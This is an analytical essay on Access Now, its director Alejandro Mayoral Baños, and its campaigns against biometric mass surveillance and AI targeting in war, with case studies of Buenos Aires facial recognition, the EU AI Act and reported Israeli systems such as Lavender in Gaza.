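# Alejandro Mayoral Baños and Access Now on AI surveillance, biometrics and AI in warfare

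## Who Mayoral Baños is and how Access Now judges technology

Access Now is an international non-profit organisation that campaigns for human rights in digital technology. Brett Solomon co-founded it in 2009, and by 2024 it had more than 140 staff. It gives technical support to people at risk, makes grants to grassroots groups, lobbies governments and companies, and runs RightsCon, a large summit on human rights and technology. On artificial intelligence (AI), it wants a ban on biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate identification or tracking of people in public by their faces, gait, voices or other bodily traits. It also wants militaries to stop using AI to choose and attack targets.

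Alejandro Mayoral Baños became executive director of Access Now on 1 October 2024, succeeding Solomon, who stepped down after 15 years (Access Now, 2024). Since January 2026 he has shared the post with Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist and long-serving board member. According to Access Now's *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026), the board wanted more leadership capacity, a better division of work and stronger fundraising. Geybulla leads on impact and programmes, so a campaign position from 2026 is at least as much hers as his.

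Dates matter here, because much of what Access Now has argued about surveillance and war is older than his tenure:

- **17 February 2021:** Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, which staff members Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) wrote.
- **2021:** Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, an open letter that six organisations drafted.
- **August 2021:** Access Now's *Submission to the European Commissions Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).
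- **2024:** a publication on Israel's use of AI in Gaza.
- **1 October 2024:** Mayoral Baños takes office.
- **16 January 2025:** his "black snakes" essay.
- **15 June 2026:** a joint statement against AI in warfare, which Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence* page summarises.
- **7 July 2026:** Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) at a United Nations meeting on AI governance, which policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena delivered.

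### From a mobile app to Access Now

Mayoral Baños is Mixtec, one of the Indigenous peoples of Mexico, and lives in Canada. His profile on Access Now's website, *Alejandro Mayoral Baños*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science, a master's in interdisciplinary studies and a doctorate in communication and culture. Both of his theses at York University in Toronto grew out of the same mobile app for Indigenous students. For the first, *Decolonizing Technology Through a Tipi* (Mayoral-Banos, 2016), he worked on the design with Indigenous members of the university's student centre. The design drew on the tipi, where strict protocols govern conduct and people may not repeat outside what they heard inside. Future of Good's *This social enterprise is building Indigenous ethical systems into digital tools* contrasts that rule with Facebook, where users can say almost anything to anyone with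 a public account.

Mayoral-Baños developed this experience into a theory in his doctorate. In *Tech Anishinaabe Medicine Wheel*, Mayoral-Baños (2021) argued that digital technologies are colonial in how people use them and are also "colonially created and designed". His work belongs to decolonial computing, which studies how computing continues the power relations of colonial rule and tries to build it differently. He proposed four design principles: Indigenous methods of making software, room for Indigenous identity inside the app, infrastructure rooted in a community, and Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves and their lands.

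If the harm lies in the design, rules about use come too late to prevent it. This is consistent with Access Now's claim that no safeguard can repair some systems, but it can also lead to responses other than bans. Mayoral Baños responded by building an alternative. In 2015 he founded the Indigenous Friends Association, which began as a home for the app and later also taught others. He took part in RightsCon in 2018 and later co-led its Indigenous Working Group (Gladstone, 2024, *Meet Alejandro Mayoral Baños*).

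An "Indigenous Friends Association" also signed the 2021 biometric letter, but it is listed as being in the United States, and Mayoral Baños's association is Canadian. The listing may be a clerical error, but it is too uncertain to count as evidence that he personally backed the ban.

### The "black snakes" essay and what came after

Three months into the job, Mayoral Baños described six threats to digital rights in Access Now's *Tackling the “black snakes” undermining digital rights worldwide*: shrinking funding for civil society, data colonialism, the erosion of rights already won, atrocities in war, the risks of AI, and the damage technology does to the climate. He calls them black snakes after a Lakota and Dakota prophecy of a black snake that crosses the land and brings destruction.

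He uses "data colonialism" to mean that governments and technology companies now take data about people's lives much as colonial powers took resources and labour. The comparison is imperfect, because copying people's data, unlike seizing their land, doesn't deprive them of it. Much of the harm that worries him comes later, when someone uses the collected data. He writes that biometric databases and AI-driven monitoring expose activists to discrimination, criminalisation and violence, and that digital tools help governments enforce anti-LGBTQ+ laws "with devastating precision". This is plausible, because a government that can identify the faces at a march or outside a bar can enforce laws that were harder to enforce when people were anonymous. But he names no database, country or case in the passage, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

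Mayoral Baños writes even less about war. He mentions that AI has helped to target airstrikes in Gaza, and in the same passage he credits technology with documenting abuses and mobilising support for victims. He sees opportunities in AI generally, but argues that without "rights-based oversight" it can reproduce bias against marginalised groups, enable mass surveillance and make critical decisions for which nobody is accountable. His remedy is to advocate for "responsible AI development" and for policies that protect human rights.

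In the essay, Mayoral Baños does not call for a ban on facial recognition or targeting software. Little should be read into this, because the essay is a new-year piece that also covers grant-making and data centres, not a policy paper, and Access Now had called for a biometric ban years before. Still, the essay is not evidence that he personally supports the bans Access Now calls for, and anyone who cites it to attribute them to him is relying on his role there.

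His later statements do little to change this. On 22 January 2025 he discussed digital authoritarianism, data governance and AI with Ghost Island Media (2025), a Taiwanese podcast network, and recommended the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). He was sharper in his opening speech at RightsCon in Taipei that February. Sunuwar (2025), in *RightsCon 2025*, quotes him attacking "digital colonization", in which he included AI innovation "at all costs" and "weaponized surveillance", and linking the abuse of technology in conflicts to the loss of millions of lives. KICTANet's *Resilience and Action* (2025) reports that he also offered the communal governance behind Indigenous technologies as a guide for resisting unchecked AI development and state surveillance. Neither account reports him specifying which systems a government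 should prohibit.

Since then his published remarks have mostly concerned the survival of organisations like his. *How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis* (Ortiz Pérez and Kay, 2025) quotes him on donors who say openly that they no longer care about human rights and would rather fund national security or "AI innovation". In May 2026 he spoke to Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, about that year's summit, which Access Now had abandoned days before it was due to open. Chinese diplomats had pressed the Zambian government over the presence of Taiwanese participants, and Mayoral Baños called excluding them a "red line". He meant a condition his organisation would not accept, whereas in AI policy the phrase refers more narrowly to a use of technology that the law prohibits outright, whatever the safeguards. He and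 Hendrix did not discuss biometrics or military AI.

So the detailed arguments on those subjects belong to Access Now's staff and its coalitions, and they presuppose some law.

### The legal ideas

Most of the rights that surveillance affects, such as privacy and freedom of assembly, are not absolute. A state may limit them if the limit passes a test of legality, necessity and proportionality. Suppose police want to match the faces of everyone in a railway station against a watchlist. Legality requires a public law precise enough for travellers to foresee when this could happen to them. Necessity requires the police to show that something less intrusive, such as officers carrying photographs of a few suspects, would not work. Proportionality requires the gain to justify the intrusion on everyone the cameras scan, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The state bears the burden of proving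 all three. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that a limit must respect the "essence" of the right, a core that the state may not violate whatever the public benefit.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. Proportionality forbids an attack if commanders expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

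This kind of proportionality differs from the kind in the railway station. Police may not kill bystanders to catch a suspect, however valuable the arrest would be, but a commander may lawfully order a strike that will foreseeably kill civilians, so long as the expected deaths are not excessive. The law sets no number for "excessive". Human rights law still applies in wartime, but courts read it alongside these more permissive rules. A critic who calls an AI targeting system disproportionate could therefore be using the word in either sense. Often the stronger complaint is that the software picked out the wrong person, which is a failure of distinction, or that nobody took the time to check, which is a failure of precaution.

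The standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect rights, even where the local government does not. A company should adopt a human rights policy, investigate what harm its products and business relationships may do, act on what it finds, and help to repair harm that it caused or contributed to. A cloud provider whose customer uses its servers for unlawful surveillance may not have caused the harm itself, but under the principles it should still use its leverage over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the contract. No court can enforce the principles directly, which helps to explain why Access Now asked at the UN in July 2026 for binding legal standards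 on AI and surveillance technology.

### Rights or risks

In February 2021 the European Commission was two months away from proposing the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It had already said that it wanted a risk-based law, with heavier duties for systems more likely to do serious harm. The Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed treating a system as high-risk if it was used both in a risky sector, such as health, and in a way likely to create significant risks. A few uses, including hiring and remote biometric identification, might count as high-risk in any sector.

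Hidvegi and colleagues thought this was the wrong starting point. They argued that risk assessment suits a company weighing dangers to its own operations. Under the Commission's plan, companies would weigh their own interests against other people's rights, with an obvious motive to find the risk low. A system wrongly classed as low-risk would also escape scrutiny. They gave the example of software that guesses a person's gender from their face, which can look trivial but systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people.

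Access Now instead wanted whoever builds or deploys a system to prove, through a mandatory human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate rights. This requirement would cover every application in the public and private sectors. A risk assessment could follow to decide how to act on the findings. Access Now also wanted a ban on uses that are incompatible with rights from the outset.

The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about remote biometric identification, which compares a person captured at a distance with a database of many people, usually without that person's participation. A risk-based regulator classes it as high-risk and looks for ways to reduce the risk, such as more accurate matching, better training data, logs, and a human who checks each match. If the operator takes these measures, it may run the cameras. Access Now's staff first asked whether scanning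 everyone who walks past is compatible with those people's rights, and concluded that it is not. On that view, a more accurate system is no improvement, because it identifies everyone more reliably.

They wrote that rights are "non-negotiable" and that nobody can balance them against companies' interests. But human rights law does balance rights against other interests, through the proportionality test, and those interests aren't always commercial. Police may be looking for an abducted child, for example. Justifying a ban therefore requires showing either that scanning whole crowds destroys the essence of privacy or that no real deployment could ever pass the necessity test. Both claims are arguable, and neither follows from the idea that rights come first.

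Risk-based regulation also has more merit than the 2021 post suggests. Regulators have few staff, and requiring a full impact assessment for every spam filter would leave them less time for police databases. Graduated duties spare small developers of harmless software from heavy requirements. They can also prevent harm before a victim has to discover it and sue. And they cover physical safety, where a faulty medical device may injure people even if no one set out to limit a right. Opponents of the Commission's plan went further and wanted the high-risk class to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now agreed that the classification method should be objective, but replied that its purpose was to protect rights and that keeping the class small was not a legitimate goal in itself.

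A risk-based law can still include prohibitions. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 prohibits practices it classes as unacceptable, including some police use of live facial recognition, subject to exceptions. Much of the practical dispute is over those exceptions and who has to prove what, and Access Now was willing to argue these points within the Commission's risk-based approach. In August 2021 it called the proposed Act "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. It then helped to draft a statement in which 115 organisations asked for a more flexible approach to risk within the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* summarises that statement. Access Now headlined its verdict on the final law "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

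In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta have since restated the original case and added a worry that other countries will copy the Act. They favor the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and say the Act departs from it. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, also doubt that rights drive the EU's rules on AI. They trace those rules to Europe's particular culture, politics and history, and conclude that a country that cares about rights has no special reason to follow Europe's lead.

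## Why Access Now wants facial recognition banned in public places

Access Now objects to facial recognition in public mainly because the systems pick out the wrong people and let whoever runs them identify and follow everyone else. Better software would reduce the mistakes, but it wouldn't reduce the tracking and may make it easier.

### How a camera picks out a face

Software finds each face in a camera image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The software compares this template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

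A match score never proves identity, because strangers can look alike and the same person can score low in poor light or ten years after the stored photograph was taken. With a lower threshold, the system catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers.

One-to-one verification compares a face with a single template, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. One-to-many identification compares a face with everyone in a database, as when police scan a street for people on a watchlist. Each name police add is one more person a passerby could be mistaken for, so false matches increase with the size of the watchlist as well as the number of people scanned.

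Suppose that 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 20 of them are on a watchlist. A facial recognition system that detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else produces 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 15% of its alerts are right, despite the low error rate, because so few people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

Now suppose that better software cuts the false-alert rate tenfold and still finds 90% of the wanted people. It produces 18 true alerts and 10 false ones, so nearly two thirds are correct. This benefits the 90 people whom the system no longer wrongly flags, but it still makes a template of each of the 100,000 faces. If the operator kept the templates, or loaded a list of trade unionists, the improved software would track people more reliably than the old software.

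### The letter of June 2021

On 7 June 2021 Access Now published the open letter it had drafted with Amnesty International, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC. Access Now announced more than 175 signatories that day and later reported more than 200 on its campaign page, including individuals such as Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

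Statewatch's *The potential for abuse is too great* includes the full letter, whose signatories want to stop governments and companies from identifying, singling out or tracking people by face, gait, voice, personal appearance or any other biometric trait. They also object to software that claims to detect gender or emotion. The places they list include parks, schools, libraries, workplaces, transport hubs, stadiums, housing developments and social media. They want courts to exclude matches as evidence in prosecutions, and states to compensate people harmed by the technology. Unlocking a phone is mostly outside the letter's scope, but the signatories object to one-to-one systems that build large, reusable central databases.

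The letter demands a ban on uses that "enable mass surveillance and discriminatory targeted surveillance", which might still allow, for example, an afternoon's search for a missing child. Elsewhere it says that nobody should ever use these technologies in public spaces. This stricter reading fits the rest of the letter better, because the signatories also reject anonymised data, processing inside the camera and a temporary moratorium as solutions.

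Access Now's central claim is that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". This is literally true, but it is a weak argument for a ban, because no safeguard fully eliminates the threat from police firearms or phone taps either, and most people accept those. A ban needs the stronger premise that the remaining danger outweighs the benefit in every realistic deployment. The letter asserts this too, and adds that further investigation would only confirm it. The position is hard to test because it predicts what evidence will show before anyone has gathered it.

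The letter makes a better argument about what it calls function creep. Police who tap a phone start from a suspect, but to find one suspect with live facial recognition, they must process the face of everyone who passes. Once the cameras and software are running, police can switch from looking for murderers to looking for protesters just by changing the list of faces, and nobody in the street can see the change. Verónica Arroyo, then a Latin America policy associate at Access Now, said at the launch that governments' legal safeguards in the region were "only a facade to mask the harms".

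### What the police gain, and what a strict law could fix

Police argue that courts want thousands of people whom officers could not recognise from memory, and that cameras can find some of them. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, from deployments that scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. At that rate, the imaginary station would have about one false alert every three days.

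This largely answers the objection about errors, at least for one force at the threshold it uses. It doesn't show how many of the 962 people officers would have caught anyway, and ten errors are too few to compare ethnic groups reliably. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a different system, which police use to search recorded images, and its results became public in December 2025. At a low threshold, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. So if a force lowers its threshold to catch more suspects, most of the extra mistakes may affect minorities, and a low average error rate would reveal little about this.

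A strict law could deal with much of it. It could set the threshold, require a judge to approve every name, limit the hours and places of each deployment, and order police to delete unmatched templates immediately. Deletion would also answer much of the objection about tracking, because police would keep no record of where everyone else had gone. The law's success would depend on police obeying it and on outsiders being able to tell if they didn't.

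### Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) describes how software took identity numbers from CONARC, the national list of people wanted by the courts, and used them to fetch biometric data from the national identity registry. The software loaded the data into a search engine and then into the city's street cameras, which generated alerts. The process ran automatically, and nobody monitored it.

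On paper, a ministerial resolution restricted how the city could use the system and required it to destroy the data once a court order lapsed, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026).

*Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2023), a judgment of the city's administrative appeals court, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, records the city's defence. The city argued that officers first validated a person's identity and then consulted the court that wanted them. A 2019 government note cited by one of the plaintiffs listed 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 false positives, so about 8% of these detentions were of the wrong person. The city blamed clerical mistakes in CONARC and in court paperwork, and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019. If the city was right about the cause, a perfect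 matching algorithm would have made the same mistakes, because it would have correctly matched people to entries that should not have existed.

The city also told the court that the system recognised biometric data rather than resemblance and had no error threshold. This is hard to believe, since the city itself said the software looked for similarities across 562 points on the face. The city may not have known how the system worked, because it had only licensed the program and the developer would not reveal the source code.

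In El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*, the city's deputy head of government, Emmanuel Ferrario, credits facial recognition with the detention of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. The total is close to the 2,048 people that the city reported to the court, but it is doubtful that they were all murderers and rapists. By the city's own account, removing minor offences from CONARC helped to shrink it from 46,000 records to 19,000.

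The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) sued in 2020, and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS) later joined the case. Access Now took part from 2021 as an amicus curiae, an outside party that offers the court arguments. The litigation revealed far worse problems than clerical errors. Amnesty International reports that the city had retrieved biometric data from the registry about ten million times, for a wanted list of at most 40,000 people. It had also loaded 15,459 people who were not on the list into the system. According to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*, the records of seven million people were involved, including those of the president and members of the Supreme Court.

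A rule already prohibited searching for anyone but fugitives, but someone broke it thousands of times, and it took a lawsuit to expose the violations. This is the strongest evidence in the case for Access Now's position.

Judge Roberto Gallardo first suspended the system after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list, as La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* reports. The city's highest court then removed him from the case and accepted the city's challenge to his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But another judge ruled against the system in September 2022, and the appeals court agreed in April 2023. The court said the city could restart it only after the oversight bodies were working, experts had tested whether the software affected some groups more than others, and the city had informed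 residents through neighbourhood security forums.

The appeals court refused to declare the system wholly unconstitutional. The judges thought that would be premature because the system had never run with all the safeguards the law required. Two residents had asked what Argentina's military dictatorship would have done with such a system. The judges called the question hypothetical and unfounded, and wrote that elected bodies had adopted this system and that a dictatorship can abuse any policy, including those on schools and hospitals.

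That is a serious reply to Access Now, because abuses in a system where safeguards were ignored can't prove that enforced safeguards fail. But a government that wrote limits for itself and then ignored them gives little reason to trust the next set. The comparison with schools also seems weak, because a dictatorship would have to rebuild a school system to serve its purposes but could use a citywide network of facial recognition cameras on its first day.

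The system stayed off for years. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that a court kept the suspension in place in February 2024 because the parties could not agree on how to audit the software. In October 2026 Abel reported that the suspension was over, on condition that auditors could examine the system. The parties had still not agreed on the kind of audit. The options ranged from comparing the system's inputs and outputs to taking the software apart and testing each module. The city now wants a new supplier and has reportedly hired Clearview AI, an American company. Judges would have to request each profile, and the supplier could not train its own AI on the city's footage. These rules are close to the strict law that defenders of facial recognition propose, so the new system would be a much fairer test of safeguards than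 the first version was.

Other parts of Argentina have not waited for the result. Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, reports that similar systems are advancing in several provinces.

Amnesty International also looked for the effect on people who had done nothing wrong, interviewing 21 Buenos Aires residents in late 2025, including journalists, activists and pensioners. Some avoided protests or censored themselves because they believed the state was watching. The sample is small and tilted towards people who protest, and the interviewees also feared drones, social media monitoring and police violence. The city's live facial recognition was off at the time. The findings support the letter's claim that the mere idea of such a system can deter people, but also suggest that switching one off doesn't remove the fear.

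### What the EU made law

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

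Even then, a country must first pass a law that allows it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. Loading an entire national list that includes minor offences, as Buenos Aires did, would be illegal.

The Act is less strict about recorded footage, classing later searches as high-risk but permitting them. Police looking for a suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, but they don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no connection to an offence. The 2021 letter does not distinguish between live and recorded images, presumably because a protester is just as exposed if police search footage of a march the next morning.

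These duties for recorded footage were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the real-time prohibition. During the delay, the Act's authorisation rule for recorded footage would not apply, though EU data protection law already lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

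By the letter's standard, the final Act fails mainly because of the exceptions to its real-time prohibition, since cameras that police install to find an abducted child remain in place after the child is home. Access Now similarly judged the Act a victory for law enforcement. The prohibition also does not cover private companies, social media or border controls.

### The turn to borders

Access Now's more recent work on biometrics has focused on borders. In September 2025 it contributed to the ProtectNotSurveil coalition's reply to the Commission's plans for Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency (ProtectNotSurveil, 2025). The coalition called the expansion of Frontex's surveillance capacities reckless. EDRi's *ProtectNotSurveil coalition raises alarm about EU’s Frontex expansion plans* (2025) notes that the agency's budget had grown from 6 million to 922 million euros.

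In March 2026 Access Now published a map of at least 450 companies that had pitched more than 600 products at events held by Frontex, the police agency Europol and eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large border and security databases. Biometrics was one of the three main categories. The map doesn't show what the agencies bought, but it does show that sellers had regular access to the officials who plan these systems. Caterina Rodelli, an Access Now policy analyst, criticised this as a "marriage of convenience". *Digital Borders Exposed* (Rodelli, 2026) announced an interactive tool about the EU's border technology, which the coalition launched in November 2026.

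The distinction between verification and identification is less clear at borders, because an image collected for one can later be used for the other. A passport gate usually runs a one-to-one check on a traveller's face, which seems harmless compared with a camera over a crowd. But if the authorities keep the image in a central database, another agency can later search that database for a match to a face captured on the street.

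## AI targeting in Gaza and the case against it

Access Now argues that the same reuse of data had far worse results in Gaza. Israel had kept the population under surveillance for years, and after October 2023 its military used the data to help choose whom to bomb. It used target-generation systems, which analyse data to propose people or buildings to attack. These are one kind of AI decision-support system, software that informs a military decision that a person formally makes. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call.

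### Three systems

The Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Abraham reported in November 2023 that AI was helping the army generate more potential targets than ever before. A September 2024 Human Rights Watch analysis of the military's digital tools lists the Gospel's reported targets as military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told journalists that power targets are civilian structures the army hits to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. International humanitarian law has no such category, so an attacker must still show that the building is a military objective.

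Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people the army has already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have come home.

### From phone records to an air strike

*Lavender*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. They said the process began with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army trained the software on records of known militants. The software then identified characteristics these people shared and searched for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, suggests that such characteristics might include being in a WhatsApp group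 with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.

Human Rights Watch thinks the method was "positive unlabeled learning". The trainers have a list of people they believe to be militants but no matching list of confirmed civilians, so the software can only learn to find people who resemble those on the list. Resemblance is a poor guide in a war, because bombing makes ordinary people move house and lend each other phones. The list was also doubtful. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team, said it included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software would tend to flag other rescue workers too.

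Officers then chose the score above which someone counted as a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they lowered the threshold for attack on days with too few targets. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police and civil defence staff.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check could not catch what he called the most common mistake, a militant giving his phone to his son, his brother or another man. The army had a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve the system's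 output before it took effect, but B. said he had "zero added value" beyond his stamp of approval.

Officers entered the names into Where's Daddy and waited. Other software estimated how many civilians were in each house. If the army believed that half a neighbourhood had fled, the software counted five people in a home with ten registered residents, and nobody watched the house to check. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. Three said it used unguided bombs on these men to save the expensive ones. In one strike, the target was at home at 8 p.m. but had left by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

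### Why 3,700 is not a death toll

B. said Lavender flagged 37,000 people at its peak. Ten percent of that is 3,700, but this is not the number of people Israel killed by misidentifying them.

The army did not strike everyone it flagged, and no source said how many of the 37,000 it attacked. The length of the list changed with the threshold, but the 10% error rate came from one sample at one time. A lower threshold would presumably have let in more mistakes. The sample was also small. If it contained 300 people, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The intelligence staff counted a person as an error if they found no affiliation with Hamas, by a definition that one source called vague. After strikes on junior targets, the army didn't check whom it had killed, so it could not have counted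 wrongful deaths.

The figure of 3,700 may be far too low as a measure of harm to civilians, because it leaves out everyone Lavender never flagged. If a bomb killed a correctly identified fighter and ten of his relatives, the relatives' deaths would not count toward Lavender's error rate.

### What Israel says, and how good the evidence is

The IDF, Israel's military, told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and accused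 Hamas of using civilians as shields. Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas operates among civilians, but said the army routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity.

The denial about prediction is hard to believe because there is strong evidence, some of it from the army itself, that the army had software for scoring people. In February 2023, Unit 8200's head of AI gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

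The evidence about how officers used the scores is weaker, because it rests on anonymous testimony. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that without documents he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. He also says The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilian deaths. Israel's military censor must review such articles before publication, but its approval doesn't mean the army accepts their claims.

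The sources also disagree about timing. They said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save munitions. Another said everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army may have bombed from unchecked lists for a few days at most, but if the other source is right, it did so for much longer.

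Human Rights Watch found some evidence of its own in May 2024, when it discovered data that the military had apparently left by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It resembled press descriptions of a fourth tool, which uses mobile phone signals to estimate how many people remain in an area. Such estimates could make a crowded block look empty, because Israel had cut the power lines and many people could not charge their phones.

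Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army has a tool that does what Where's Daddy reportedly does. But it couldn't establish when or where the army used any of the four tools, or what other information officers consulted. It therefore concludes only that if soldiers act on Lavender's or the Gospel's output without enough scrutiny and harm civilians, they violate the laws of war and may be committing war crimes. It doesn't class the tools as autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack.

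### Access Now's case for a ban

Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* (2024) goes further, with less evidence. It relies mainly on press investigations, especially Abraham's, and asks governments to ban target-generation systems such as Lavender altogether.

Access Now compares Lavender to predictive policing, in which police use software to guess which children might commit crimes or where to send patrols. The comparison fits how the software works, since both kinds rank people by their resemblance to earlier suspects and so repeat the mistakes of whoever listed those suspects. But the presumption of innocence doesn't carry over directly, because soldiers, unlike police, may lawfully kill a member of an armed group without a trial. Human Rights Watch offers a better equivalent, the presumption in the laws of war that a person is a civilian. A system that marks people for attack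 because they resemble militants reverses that presumption.

Access Now's main argument is that innocent people die if a targeting system malfunctions, and that there is no robust way to test such a system because it is so difficult to establish who belongs to Hamas. For the first claim, it cites the flawed training data, the 10% error rate and the 20-second check. But the 10% figure came from a test, so citing it is consistent with the second claim only if the figure is no more than the army's opinion of its own software.

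The second part of Access Now's argument is meant to show that cleaner data, a higher threshold and a day of checking instead of 20 seconds would not make Lavender acceptable. Access Now says that even when the system works as intended, it treats people as statistical data points, speeds up the killing and lets officers shift responsibility for it onto a machine, so no "ethical or humane" use of it is possible.

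As an argument about dignity, this is too broad. It also applies to an analyst who uses a paper file to judge a stranger by his phone calls and friends, and few people would ban such files. Software used only to decide whom analysts investigate first might even spare some civilians, if the analysts actually investigated.

Scale is a better reason for a ban. Unit 8200's commander complained in his book that people were a "bottleneck" because they could not produce enough targets. In earlier wars, intelligence officers had built a case against each of a few dozen senior commanders. No army can do that for 37,000 people in a few weeks, so users of a system that produces names at that rate must either ignore most of the names or fail to check them properly. On this view, the 20-second check was a predictable result of what the army wanted the software for. That supports a ban on mass target generation,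 but not on software that helps analysts examine a small number of cases.

Access Now also wants to abolish the surveillance behind the targeting, including biometric databases. Citing The New York Times, it says that Israel has collected and catalogued the faces of Palestinians in Gaza without their knowledge or consent. The system reportedly uses Google Photos and technology from Corsight, an Israeli company, to pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. Ynetnews reports that three anonymous Israeli intelligence officials confirmed the programme's existence to the newspaper. Access Now doesn't show that face matches fed into Lavender, although the Unit 8200 commander's book lists photos among the useful data. Access Now also repeats a suggestion that Lavender used WhatsApp metadata, without saying how the army would have obtained it.

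This demand follows from the argument, because Lavender cannot score people without data about them. But phone records and population registries have ordinary civilian uses, and any army at war will try to intercept its enemy's calls. Access Now does not say which databases a state could keep.

### Policy or software?

One reply to Access Now is that Israeli commanders caused the harm and would have done so with or without AI. They decided to treat every junior militant as a target, to bomb men at home with their families, to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each militant and to stop checking the results. None of these decisions required machine learning. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, though AI could have improved its targeting. B. trusted the statistics more than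 he trusted "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

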